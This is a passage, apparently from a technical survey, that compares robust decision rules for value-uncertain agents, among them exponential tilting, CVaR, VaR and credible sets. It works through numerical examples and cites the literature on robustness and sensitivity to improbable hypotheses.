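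Watson and Holmes defend the KL divergence with a uniqueness theorem adapted from earlier work by Bissiri and colleagues. Suppose a loss is the sum of two parts, each calculated from a different batch of data. An agent that tilts for the first part, then tilts the resulting weights for the second, should end up with the same weights as an agent that tilts once for the total. Exponential tilting meets this requirement because exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b). By the theorem, no other penalty of this form gives an update that meets it.

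The proof needs only two hypotheses. If the first step multiplies a weight by x and the second multiplies it by y, consistency requires

g′(xy) = g′(x) + g′(y) − g′(1)

for all positive x and y. Only a logarithm turns products into sums in this way, and a logarithmic g′ leads back to the KL divergence. A cap fails the test, because an opponent who may multiply a weight by 20 in each of two steps can multiply it by up to 400.

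Tilting also avoids the problem of whether to learn or reweight first. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by a likelihood and tilting multiplies it by exp(−η · U_i), so the order doesn't matter for a given plan and a fixed η. Observing an irrelevant coin toss leaves the tilted weights of the value hypotheses unchanged.

Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, accepts the worst-case reasoning for losses that depend only on unknown parameters, but finds it unnatural for losses on data the agent has already seen, since those data are not uncertain. A plan's payoffs under the value hypotheses belong to the first kind, so his objection does not apply to the rule. It does weaken the theorem as an argument for the rule, because the theorem uses losses on data already seen.

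### False robustness and a moving worst case

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, object that a fixed radius protects less and less as data accumulate. In their example, an agent estimates an unknown number under squared-error loss, and its posterior is normal with variance v/n after n observations. At the best estimate, the worst-case loss within a fixed radius is a constant multiple of the ordinary expected loss, about 1.8 times for a radius of 0.1. With v = 1, the worst case is about 0.018 after 100 observations and 0.00018 after 10,000. If the model is wrong and the true number is 0.5 away from the estimate, the actual loss is 0.25 in both cases. They say the result is probably a "fake impression of robustness".

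The same can happen to an agent that learns values with a wrong model of the demonstrator. If many demonstrations lower the probability of H3 to one in a million, raising it to 0.40 takes a distance of 4.9 instead of 0.9. Tilting at η = 0.1 gives H3 a weight of 0.001 against plan A. CVaR does no better, because at α = 0.05 it caps that weight at 0.00002.

Robert and Rousseau suggest that another distance, L1, might behave differently, though they are far from certain. With L1, the opponent could move a fixed amount of probability, such as five percentage points, to any hypothesis, however improbable. This would protect against an overconfident posterior, but invented hypotheses would regain much of the influence that made Wald's rule unattractive.

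Robert and Rousseau's other main objection is that the worst-case distribution depends on the decision. In the example, H3 has a weight of 0.96 when the agent evaluates plan A and 0.04 when it evaluates plan B. They accept this for evaluating a given action but find it hard to interpret when the agent is looking for a new one. They think it conflicts with Bayesian principles, under which beliefs do not depend on what the agent plans to do.

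This is a fair complaint if the weights are meant as beliefs. They are less strange as moves in a game where the agent goes first, and maximin and CVaR have the same feature. Watson and Holmes also compare the two plans under a single distribution, which they get by tilting on the difference between the plans' payoffs. The nearest weights at which plan B matches plan A are at a distance of 0.006 and give H3 a weight of 0.037. The agent can then judge whether that weight for H3 is credible.

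A small tilt can change the best choice even when little is at stake. Watson and Holmes studied schedules for breast cancer screening, where the best one under their model started at age 59 and repeated every 15 months. A small tilt made another schedule better, but similar schedules had nearly the same expected losses, so choosing the wrong one would have added little expected loss. In their vaccine example, a small tilt overturned the original choice, but under random changes to the weights that choice was still the most likely to be best. Robert and Rousseau prefer the random changes.

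Choosing the radius is harder than choosing α, because a distance of 0.43 has no everyday meaning. Watson and Holmes call this an open problem. They suggest not going beyond the point where 1 per cent of the samples hold 99 per cent of the weight. That is a distance of 4.5, which would allow the full worst case in the three-plan example. Hansen and Sargent would include only models that are hard to distinguish statistically from the reference model with the available data. In *Rejoinder* (2017), Watson and Holmes restate the central idea of their approach and respond to themes common to the discussants' comments.

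### One form for all the rules

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, show that a large class of cautious rules has a single form:

score = min over q of [ Σ q_i · U_i + c(q) ]

Here c(q) is the penalty the opponent incurs for using the weights q. It is convex, never negative, and zero for at least one choice of weights.

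Strzalecki lists the six conditions on preferences that are together equivalent to this form. Four are routine, such as being able to rank any two plans and preferring one that pays more under every hypothesis. The fifth is that a mixture of two equally good plans is at least as good as either. The sixth is that when two plans are each mixed with the same sure payoff in the same proportion, the size of that payoff doesn't affect which mixture is better.

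These conditions give a concave score that rises by k when every payoff rises by k. One can then define the penalty c(q) as the largest amount by which any plan's score exceeds its average payoff under q, so no plan scores more than its average payoff under q plus c(q). Concavity ensures that for each plan some q makes the two equal, because a flat surface can touch the score's graph at any chosen point without passing below it anywhere. Ball (2023), in *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations*, gives a proof that relies mainly on the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that such a surface exists.

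The rules differ only in their costs:

| Rule | Weights with zero cost | Cost of other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | the posterior only | infinite |
| Maximin | all | none |
| Hard set | all that stay on the members of the set | infinite |
| CVaR | all with q_i ≤ p_i/α | infinite |
| KL radius | all within distance r | infinite |
| Exponential tilting | the posterior only | (1/η) · KL(q, p) |

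VaR does not fit the penalty form because mixing two projects can make it worse. The two projects used earlier to show that VaR is not coherent each have a VaR of 0 at α = 0.05, but a mix of half of each loses 50 with a probability of 8 per cent, so its VaR is −50.

CVaR therefore imposes a hard constraint too, but on distributions over hypotheses instead of on individual hypotheses. At α = 0.05, a distribution with 0.40 on H3 counts fully and one with 0.41 is excluded. A hard set lets the opponent put all the weight on any member, but CVaR allows this only for a hypothesis with a posterior of at least α.

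Tilting has no such boundary, but the plan it selects depends on the units of payoff. When every penalty is zero or infinite, multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies all scores by ten and leaves the choice unchanged. With tilting at η = 0.1, the same change moves the agent from plan B to plan C, because it affects the choice in the same way as raising η to 1.

Strzalecki shows that the KL penalty is the only one in this class that satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two plans have the same value under some hypothesis, the size of that shared value should not affect which plan is better. Maximin violates it. Suppose one plan has value 2 under H1 and 5 under H2, another has value 3 under both, and the two plans have the same value under H3. Maximin ranks the second plan higher if that shared value is 10, but ranks the plans equally if it is 0.

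Tilting satisfies the principle because it ranks plans by the posterior average of −exp(−η · U_i), and terms that two plans share cancel when the plans are compared. A tilting agent behaves exactly like one that averages a transformed payoff that magnifies losses. This supports Armstrong's view that an average can express caution, at least for this form of caution.

The transformation applies only to uncertainty about the hypotheses. Strzalecki illustrates this with Ellsberg's two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 balls in an unknown mixture. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red has a value of 0.5 for the first urn. For the second urn, an agent that gives red and black even odds and has η = 1 values the bet at −ln(0.5 · exp(−1) + 0.5), or about 0.38. Similarly, an agent with value hypotheses averages over chance outcomes as usual within each U_i and applies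 the transformation only across the hypotheses.

### Sets with a penalty inside or around them

Some rules combine a boundary with gradual weights. Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, give each distribution a degree of confidence, drop those below a threshold, and divide a plan's average payoff under each remaining distribution by its confidence. The lowest result is the plan's score. Suppose a plan averages 6 under a distribution with confidence 1, 2 under one with confidence 0.5, and 0 under one with confidence 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 excludes the third distribution, so the score is the smaller of 6/1 = 6 and 2/0.5 = 4, which is 4. Without the threshold, the score would be 0, because 0/0.1 = 0.

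Division softens the worst case only if payoffs are not negative, because dividing −60 by 0.5 gives −120. This rule therefore needs a zero point below every payoff. Unlike tilting, it does not depend on the units, but adding a constant to every payoff can change which option it selects.

*Confidence and ambiguity* instead moves the boundary of the set of distributions, which depends on both how implausible each distribution is and what is at stake in the choice. Such a rule could use a larger set for a self-driving car than for a robot vacuum cleaner.

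Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, put the penalty outside the set. The decision maker starts with a set of models that have some scientific or practical motivation but fears that none of them is correct. The opponent can use any model in the set for free and pays for the distance between any other distribution and the nearest member. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe the outside distributions as a "protective belt". With a KL price, the score is the lowest tilted score over the set:

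min over p in the set of [ −(1/η) · ln Σ p_i · exp(−η · U_i) ]

For an agent with value hypotheses, the set could contain the posteriors from several reasonable priors. Suppose one posterior gives H3 a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0.06, and the ratio of H1 to H2 is the same in both. At η = 0.1, plan A scores −32.0, B 6.7 and C 5, so the agent still picks B. If the penalty is infinite, the rule becomes ordinary maximin over the set. In this interpretation, using a hard set means fully trusting the models in it.

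Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from two rankings. The first places one plan above another only if it is better when evaluated relative to each model in the set, so many pairs remain unranked. The second ranks every pair. An axiom of caution connects them by requiring the decision maker to take a sure payoff unless the first ranking favours the uncertain plan. This axiom produces the minimum over the set, and without it other ways of combining the models are possible.

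A KL penalty around a set of models adds nothing if each model puts all its probability on one hypothesis, because the KL distance from such a model to any other distribution is infinite. A hypothesis with zero probability under every model in the set also remains excluded.

They also consider a two-layer version, in which an inner penalty covers errors within each model and an outer penalty covers errors in the models' probabilities. If each model is a value hypothesis together with its predictions about the world, the posterior belongs to the outer layer. As the weight on the outer penalty falls to zero, the rule approaches the minimum score over all models with nonzero probability, and as the weight grows without limit, it approaches the average of the models' scores. The outer penalty can also be zero on a fixed set of distributions and infinite elsewhere, so an agent could use CVaR for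 its uncertainty about values and tilting for its uncertainty about the world.

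## How each rule decides which hypotheses count

A hard set and CVaR both set a weight cap, which is the most weight the imagined opponent may put on a single hypothesis. A hypothesis with a cap of 1 is a full member of the worst case, because the opponent can put all the weight on it. A cap of 0 excludes the hypothesis, and a cap in between makes it a partial member.

### A step and a ramp

The simplest hard set admits every hypothesis whose posterior probability reaches a fixed threshold, so its weight cap is a step from 0 to 1. Under CVaR the cap is

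min(1, p_i/α)

which rises in proportion to the posterior probability and stays at 1 from p_i = α onwards. With the threshold and α both at 0.05, the caps are as follows:

| Posterior probability | Cap with a threshold | Cap under CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.051 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.049 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.02 |
| one in a million | 0 | 0.00002 |

The coverage and fraction rules also produce a step, but its position depends on the rest of the posterior. At 95 per cent coverage, the least probable hypothesis in the set has a posterior of 0.08 in the three-plan example and 0.001 if there are a thousand equally probable hypotheses. The CVaR ramp always reaches 1 at a posterior of α. With the thousand hypotheses, every cap is 0.02, so the opponent has to spread its weight over at least 50 of them.

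The bound without a cut-off that Bengio and colleagues considered multiplies each theory's harm probability by p_i/(δw), where w is the prior probability of the true theory. This factor has no cap, so a risk of 1 per cent could become a bound of 100 per cent. With CVaR at α = δw, applied to harm, the factor rises with p_i at the same rate but stops at 1. If no theory predicts a risk above 1 per cent, the CVaR result cannot exceed 1 per cent. CVaR also needs only samples from the posterior, sorted by predicted harm, and no separate search for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. The sample has to be large, however, because at α = 0.005 only ten of 2,000 samples fall in the tail.

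### What full membership guarantees

A plan's CVaR is at most its payoff under every full member, because the opponent may put all its weight on that hypothesis:

CVaR_α ≤ U_i whenever p_i ≥ α

Here w now denotes the prior probability of the true value hypothesis. If α ≤ δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always remains a full member, and so the CVaR of any plan never exceeds its true payoff. This guarantee is comparable to the one for a hard set with θ below δw.

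A threshold set gives this guarantee with a less pessimistic score. CVaR at level α is never higher than the payoff under any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α, so it is never higher than the worst of those payoffs, which is the threshold set's score. For example, Plan A scores 8 with a threshold of 0.05 and −19.2 with CVaR at α = 0.05. The threshold is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants a valid lower limit on the true payoff and knows a lower bound on w.

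The extra caution of CVaR gives some protection if the truth is only a partial member. Let M be the plan's highest payoff under any hypothesis. If p_i is below α, the opponent can put p_i/α on H_i and the rest on hypotheses with payoffs of at most M, so

CVaR_α ≤ (p_i/α) · U_i + (1 − p_i/α) · M

Rearranging gives a limit on how far the payoff under H_i can fall short of M:

M − U_i ≤ (α/p_i) · (M − CVaR_α)

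For plan B at α = 0.05, M is 8 and the CVaR is 1.2, a difference of 6.8. Since α/p_3 is 2.5, the payoff under H3 can be at most 2.5 × 6.8 = 17 below M, so it can't be lower than −9. The actual payoff is 0. A hard set that excludes H3 gives no such limit, since its score for a plan would be the same whether the payoff under H3 were 0 or −9,000. The limit is weaker for less probable hypotheses, and for a posterior of one in a million, α/p_i is 50,000.

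If a designer sets α too high for the full guarantee, the same formula gives a weaker one. With w = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the full guarantee needs α = 0.005. If α is 0.05 instead, then with probability at least 95 per cent, the true payoff falls short of M by at most ten times as much as the score does.

### Plausibility or payoff

Membership is all-or-nothing under the threshold and graded under the ramp. Rules also differ, independently of this, in whether membership depends on how plausible a hypothesis is or on how badly a plan does under it. Value-at-risk (VaR), for example, has all-or-nothing membership like a credible set, but selects members by payoff.

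| Rule | What membership depends on | All-or-nothing or graded | Fixed before the agent compares plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible set | plausibility | all-or-nothing | the members |
| VaR | payoff | all-or-nothing | only the probability that the set must contain |
| CVaR | plausibility for the cap, payoff for its use | graded | the caps |
| Posterior mean | plausibility | graded | the weights |

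Cohen and Hutter first define their set of hypotheses from the posterior alone, then look for the policy with the best worst case over that set. For CVaR, Watson and Holmes sort the posterior samples by loss separately for each action, so there is no fixed set, and the samples in the tail can differ between actions.

Suppose the agent finds a plan E that has payoffs of 10 under H1, −60 under H2 and 9 under H3. At α = 0.05, the tail for plan A consists of H3 and part of H2, while the tail for plan E consists only of H2. CVaR therefore includes each plan's ruinous payoff. A 95 per cent credible set contains H1 and H2 whatever the plan, so it includes plan E's ruinous payoff but excludes plan A's, which occurs under H3.

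Watson and Holmes suggest plotting each sample's loss against its posterior density to show when high losses come from the tails of the posterior. The plot would also show where the two rules are likely to disagree, since a credible set drops low-density samples and CVaR keeps them if their losses are high.

Bengio and colleagues found some evidence that selecting hypotheses by plausibility can underestimate serious risks. They ran 10,000 episodes of the bandit game with an agent that chose arms at random and could not die. They then compared the highest harm probability given by any hypothesis in the hard set with the true probability. At high values of θ, which make the set small, this estimate was at least as high as the true value far more often than the theory guarantees. But for arms that exploded half the time, it was usually too low. The good overall result came from the less dangerous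 arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

An agent that acts over several steps must also decide whether to select the tail once or at every step. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, apply CVaR at every step, using the current posterior, because a policy with the best CVaR for the whole task can stop being the best once new information arrives. They show that the repeated version is at least as cautious as a single CVaR of the total.

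Applying CVaR at each step can combine hypotheses that contradict each other. Suppose a plan loses 10 in the first step under one hypothesis, 10 in the second step under another, and nothing otherwise. Each hypothesis has a probability of 0.05, and the agent learns nothing between the steps. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of the total is −10. Applying CVaR at each step gives −20, although the plan loses no more than 10 under any single hypothesis.

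### Value-at-risk as a choice of set

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that VaR is the best worst case a plan can have over any set of the required probability:

VaR_α = max over sets S with probability at least 1 − α of [ min over S of U_i ]

Here VaR_α is the highest payoff that the plan reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. If a set of hypotheses has probability at least 1 − α and the plan's lowest payoff in it is m, then the plan pays at least m with probability at least 1 − α, so m cannot exceed VaR_α. The set of all hypotheses under which the plan pays at least VaR_α also has probability at least 1 − α, and the plan's lowest payoff in it is at least VaR_α. So the lowest payoff in the best set is exactly VaR_α.

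A plan's worst payoff over a 95 per cent credible set is never higher than its VaR at α = 0.05, so an agent that uses a credible set is maximizing a lower bound on VaR. CVaR is also never higher than VaR, because it averages payoffs at or below VaR. Whether the credible set or CVaR is more cautious depends on the plan and the posterior.

The two all-or-nothing rules leave out different hypotheses. A credible set drops the least plausible, whereas VaR drops those that are worst for the plan, up to a total probability of α. At α = 0.09, VaR can ignore H2 when it scores plan E, because H1 and H3 together have a probability of 0.92. The scores are then:

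| Plan | Worst over a 91% credible set | VaR at α = 0.09 | CVaR at α = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | −7.1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | −60 | 9 | −52.3 |

VaR picks plan E, which has an 8 per cent chance of losing 60. The credible set rules out plan E because H2 is the second most plausible hypothesis, but it picks plan A, which loses 60 under H3. CVaR picks plan C.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for agents that see some data, such as a patient's test results, and must act without knowing the diagnosis. They prove that an agent that maximizes VaR loses nothing if it receives a well-designed set of possible diagnoses instead of the full probabilities and picks the action with the best worst case over that set. The same holds for value hypotheses in place of diagnoses, because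 the argument uses only probabilities and payoffs.

A well-designed set in this sense depends on the payoffs. Kiyani and colleagues show that it need not consist of the most probable possibilities, and that a more cautious agent's set need not contain a less cautious agent's set. Both happen in the example. At α = 0.09, the best set contains H1 and H3, which lets plan E score 9. At α = 0.05, the agent is more cautious, but the best set drops H3 and contains H1 and H2, which lets plan A score 8. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, their method gave higher utility at every chosen quantile than methods that build the set in other ways. The method maximizes those quantiles, so the tests do not show that VaR is the right goal.

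Watson and Holmes mention Rostek's argument for VaR. Rostek gave axioms for agents that maximize a quantile, and thought the rule attractive because errors in the tail of the loss distribution do not affect it. The same insensitivity to the tail means that VaR does not change with the size of the loss in plan E.

### Splitting one hypothesis into eight

Suppose H2 is the hypothesis that the owner cares mostly about tidiness, and a more careful modeller divides it into eight versions. The versions differ in how the owner wants books ordered on a shelf, which none of the plans affects. They fit the evidence equally well, so each has a posterior probability of 0.01. The division changes nothing relevant to plans A, B and C.

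The 95 per cent coverage set has changed, however, because H3, with a probability of 0.02, is now the second most probable hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's rule adds H1, then H3, then four of the eight versions of H2, bringing the total to 0.96. Before the split, the set left out H3 and the agent picked plan A. Now that the set includes H3, the worst payoff of plan A is −60, and the agent picks plan C.

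The fraction rule has the same weakness. At θ = 0.021, H3 narrowly fails the test before the split because it has 2 per cent of the total probability. After the split, it ranks second and has 0.02/0.92, or 2.2 per cent, of the combined probability of itself and the hypothesis ranked above it, so it passes. Splitting can also remove a dangerous hypothesis. At θ = 0.02, the fraction rule admits H3 as a single hypothesis, but if the modeller divides it into twenty versions of 0.001 each, the rule admits none of them.

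Splitting H2 does not change CVaR at α = 0.05. Each version of H2 has a cap of only 0.2, but five of them together can carry all the opponent's weight, so H2 as a whole is still a full member. Against plan A, the opponent still puts 0.4 on H3 and divides the remaining 0.6 among three or more versions of H2, so the score is still −19.2. VaR and the posterior mean do not change either, since they depend only on the probability of each payoff.

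The betting model shows why. Its upper probability applies the CVaR ramp to events instead of single hypotheses, and "the owner cares mostly about tidiness" is one event, however many versions it has. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) also gives the model's lower probability for an event A, which is the least weight the opponent can leave on A. It is max{(1 + δ) · P(A) − δ, 0}, where δ is the mark-up and 1 + δ = 1/α. At α = 0.5, for example, the opponent cannot reduce the weight on H1 below 0.8.

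Splitting also affects the fraction rule's guarantee, but not CVaR's. If the truth is one of eight indistinguishable versions, its prior is one eighth of what it would otherwise be, so θ must be eight times smaller for the guarantee to hold. CVaR can keep the same α because its guarantee requires only that the hypotheses under which the plan does no better than under the truth have a total posterior of at least α. The worst fraction α then contains only payoffs at or below the true one. All eight versions of the truth are among these hypotheses, so their probabilities all count toward the total.

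Someone who favours hard sets can reply that the modeller should merge duplicates before building the set. This works for exact copies. Bengio and colleagues allow duplicates in their theory, and their bandit game can produce them. If two features occur in the same arms, a list that rewards only the first predicts the same results as one that rewards only the second. Near-copies are more difficult because two hypotheses may agree about plans A, B and C but disagree about a plan the agent has not thought of yet. Merging them by their payoffs would make the set depend on which plans the agent is comparing, which a credible set is supposed to avoid.

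With continuous quantities, the choice of scale has a similar effect. Suppose a robot can avoid a vase, for a payoff of 0, or take a shortcut that is worth 6 points but breaks the vase. Only the penalty c for breaking the vase is uncertain, and its natural logarithm has a normal posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A common 95 per cent credible set is the highest-density region, which contains the values with the highest posterior density. If the modeller computes this region for the logarithm of c, it runs from −1.96 to 1.96, so c can be as high as 7.1. The shortcut's worst payoff is then −1.1, and the robot avoids the vase. If the modeller computes the region for c itself, it runs from about 0.03 to 5.2. The worst payoff is then 0.8, and the robot takes the shortcut.

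The two regions differ because density is probability per unit, and a unit of the logarithm covers a much wider range of penalties when c is large. Modellers can agree on a scale in advance, but the posterior gives no reason to prefer one. The CVaR of the shortcut at α = 0.05 is −2.6 on both scales.

### More unknowns, larger sets

A credible-set rule also becomes more cautious as the number of unknown rewards grows, even if a plan's payoff is no more uncertain. If the posterior is jointly normal and the payoff is a weighted sum of the rewards, the credible-set rule, CVaR and VaR all score a plan as its mean payoff minus k standard deviations. For the credible-set rule, k grows with the number of rewards, while at α = 0.05 it stays at 2.06 for CVaR and 1.64 for VaR.

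To find k for a credible set, we rescale the d unknown rewards so that the posterior becomes d independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The natural 95 per cent set, an ellipsoid on the original scale, is then a ball around the origin. The payoff varies along only one direction in this space and falls by σ for each unit moved in the opposite direction. Its lowest value in the ball is therefore at the edge, and k is the radius. The squared distance from the origin is a sum of d squares that average 1 each, so the radius grows roughly with the square root of d.

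| Unknown rewards | k for a 95% credible ellipsoid | Probability of a payoff below this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.28 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 11.15 | less than 1 in 10^28 |

With 100 unknown rewards, an agent set to 95 per cent coverage guards each plan against events that almost never happen. The probability that a payoff falls below its CVaR stays at 2 per cent regardless of the number of unknown rewards.

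Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that changing the credible set's shape would not solve the problem. The set only needs to be large enough that each plan's payoff has a 95 per cent probability of being at least its worst-case value over the set. With enough data, every 95 per cent credible region must extend, in at least one direction, at least 2.6 times as far as this requires with ten unknowns and at least 3.4 times as far with twenty. In the normal example, a ball of radius 1.64 is large enough, although in ten dimensions it contains only a little over 1 per cent of the posterior. A set can therefore be very unlikely to contain the truth and still give a reliable lower limit for any one plan, because most of the hypotheses outside it are no worse for that plan than the worst one inside.

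Gupta tested the difference on investment portfolios. The simulated market had 72 possible monthly outcomes with unknown probabilities, and the investor wanted the highest return while keeping the CVaR of losses at or below 3 per cent. Sets large enough to contain the true probabilities with high confidence kept the risk below the limit but were very conservative. With around 250 observations, they sometimes left investing nothing as the only permitted choice. Smaller sets designed for the plan-by-plan guarantee led to much higher returns and kept the risk within the limit in at least 90 per cent of the runs, as intended. Gupta measured returns and risks under the true distribution, which makes these results more informative than many of the comparisons in the previous sections.

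*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) compares credible sets with VaR for an agent that knows its rewards but not how the world responds to its actions. In the paper's smallest example, two outcomes each give a reward of 0.25 and a third gives −1. Their posterior mean probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, so the expected reward is 0.20. An 80 per cent credible set allows the third outcome a probability of up to 0.18, which makes the worst expected reward in the set 0.025. The VaR at α = 0.2, the level that the expected reward meets or exceeds with 80 per cent probability, is 0.17.

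Lobo and colleagues then tested larger problems, scoring each method by the 5th percentile of its expected returns over fresh samples from the posterior. In an inventory problem with 30 states, their VaR method scored 458, while two ordinary credible sets scored 370 and 199. In a river-crossing problem with five states, the methods scored almost the same. The gap also depended on the shape of the set, since a credible set shaped to keep the range of payoffs small scored 454 in the inventory problem. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) likewise looks for the smallest set around the average prediction, because smaller sets are likely to be less conservative.

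### Reasons to fix the set in advance

The excess size of a credible set makes a stronger guarantee possible. If the set contains the true hypothesis, each plan's worst-case score is a valid lower limit on its true score, for all plans at once. VaR and CVaR at a fixed level give a limit for each plan separately, and the limits for different plans may fail under different hypotheses.

Suppose an agent carries out twenty plans whose payoffs depend on twenty independent normal unknowns, one for each plan. Each payoff has a 2 per cent chance of falling below its CVaR at α = 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is about a third. If the agent instead values each plan by its worst case over a 95 per cent credible set, the chance that any payoff falls below that value is at most 5 per cent. An agent that knows it will make only twenty decisions can get the same joint guarantee with less caution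 by using VaR at α = 0.0025 for each plan. This needs a k of 2.81, compared with 5.60 for the credible set in twenty dimensions. The credible set's extra caution is worthwhile mainly when nobody knows how many decisions there will be, or what they will be about.

Gupta gives two more reasons to use the larger sets. First, they remain valid for any payoff, whereas the smaller sets require payoffs with a particular mathematical form. Second, for one quadratic function of the unknowns, Gupta proves that any adequate set must be about as large as a credible region. These reasons matter less for value hypotheses, because a policy's payoff is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, a form the smaller sets can handle. However, payoffs could be nonlinear if the agent is also unsure of the dynamics.

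The other reason is that the guarantee of the smaller sets can fail if the choice of plan uses information about the truth that is not in the data behind the posterior. For example, several plans might tie for the best score, and someone might choose between them using further data. Gupta shows that the guarantee of confidence regions, the counterpart of credible sets in non-Bayesian statistics, holds for any method of choosing. The same argument applies to credible sets, since a limit that is valid for all plans is valid for whichever one the agent picks.

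A fixed set is also easier to inspect and pass on. With θ = 0.02 and a leading hypothesis at one half, a reviewer can read all the hypotheses in the set, at most 35, before the agent acts and object if a serious concern is missing. A reviewer of a CVaR agent can check the caps in advance, but must look at each plan to see which hypotheses are in its tail. A team that learns values can also give a credible set to a separate planner. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the planner knows only how likely the set is to contain the truth, choosing the plan with the best worst case over the set gives the best guarantee. A planner with the whole posterior has more information, so their result does not require it to use the set.

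## How much improbable hypotheses matter

A hypothesis affects a plan's score through its probability and through the plan's payoff under it, and a decision rule can be very sensitive to one and barely sensitive to the other. With a hard set, for example, a small change in the plan's payoff under the worst hypothesis in the set changes the score by the same amount, but a small change in that hypothesis's probability usually has no effect.

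### When the payoff changes

Under all these rules, when a plan's payoff under a hypothesis drops slightly, the plan's score falls by that drop times the weight the opponent puts on the hypothesis. Under CVaR, a hypothesis that lies wholly in the tail gets weight p_i/α. Under a hard set, the member with the lowest payoff gets weight 1 and every other hypothesis gets 0. The table varies plan A's payoff under H3 with everything else fixed.

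| Plan A's payoff under H3 | Posterior mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 | 95% set | 99% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.64 | 4.8 | 8 | 0 |
| −60 | 8.44 | −19.2 | 8 | −60 |
| −61 | 8.42 | −19.6 | 8 | −61 |
| −600 | −2.36 | −235.2 | 8 | −600 |
| Fall in score per point | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the posterior mean gives up plan A once the plan's payoff under H3 drops below −114. The CVaR agent does so at payoffs below 0.5, and the 99 per cent agent at payoffs below 5. The 95 per cent agent would still pick plan A if the payoff were minus a billion.

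CVaR limits the influence of an invented catastrophe but does not remove it. H4, which a critic of maximin could invent to discredit plan C, assigns C a payoff of −100. If H4 has a probability of one in a million, it lowers C's CVaR at α = 0.05 by only 0.002. To bring C down to plan B's score of 1.2 at that probability, the critic would have to claim a loss of about 190,000.

### When the probability changes

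Plan A's payoff under H3 now stays at −60 while the probability of H3 varies. H1 and H2 share the remaining probability in the same ratio as before.

| Probability of H3 | Posterior mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 | 95% set | 99% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.77 | 6.64 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.009 | 9.21 | −4.24 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 8.44 | −19.2 | 8 | −60 |
| 0.049 | 6.41 | −58.64 | 8 | −60 |
| 0.051 | 6.28 | −60 | −60 | −60 |

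Each percentage point of probability added to H3 lowers plan A's CVaR by 13.6 points, until CVaR reaches −60. Gotoh and colleagues give the general rate. If a little probability moves from outside the tail to the worst hypothesis, CVaR falls, per unit of probability moved, by the gap between VaR and the worst payoff divided by α. For plan A, the gap is 68 and the rate is 68/0.05 = 1,360, or 13.6 points per percentage point.

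The score under the 95 per cent set does not change until H3 reaches a probability of 0.05, when it drops by 68 points at once. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, find the same sudden jump in VaR and the same gradual change in CVaR as a loss of 1 becomes more probable.

The CVaR agent switches from plan A to plan C when H3 has a probability of only 0.22 per cent, so small errors in that probability can change its choice too. But as with small errors in α, the plan it chooses is still almost as good as the best one by its own measure. By contrast, if the probability of H3 is close to 5 per cent, an agent with a 95 per cent set may value plan A at 8 before an observation and at −60 after it.

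### Stable estimates or ignored disasters

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, studied this contrast using 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio. At α = 0.01, the VaR was a loss of $8.89 million, and the expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) was $9.29 million. They then measured how much adding one scenario changed each estimate. According to their formula, adding a $20 million loss raises expected shortfall by about 12 per cent, and adding a $200 million loss roughly triples it. In either case, VaR moves only to a neighbouring scenario's loss.

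They call an estimate robust if a small change in the distribution behind the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, however large the sample is. A change counts as small if it moves little probability, even if it moves it far. Estimates of VaR taken directly from the data are robust wherever the quantile is unique. Estimates of expected shortfall taken the same way are robust for no distribution, because the effect of an extra loss grows with its size at a rate of 1/α. Non-unique quantiles matter for VaR when the posterior is a short list of hypotheses. For example, the quantile for plan A is not unique when H3 has a probability of exactly 0.05, and the score jumps at that point.

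Cont and colleagues defend robustness, arguing that an unstable estimate has little practical use even if the measure behind it is coherent. They propose averaging VaR over a range of levels that leaves out the most extreme losses. For plan A, leaving out the worst 1 per cent and averaging over the next 4 per cent gives −9 instead of −19.2. Leaving out the worst 2 per cent removes H3 altogether and gives 8.

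Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, draw the opposite conclusion from this result. Two distributions can be close in this sense and still have completely different tails, so a measure can pass the test only if it nearly ignores the tail. Even the ordinary average fails. They point out that the financial crisis showed how badly people can underestimate risk when they misjudge the tail. They therefore replace the yes-or-no label with an index that runs from zero, for full sensitivity to the tail, to infinity, for robustness in the strict sense. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) similarly notes that expected shortfall was meant to correct VaR's lack of sensitivity to risk.

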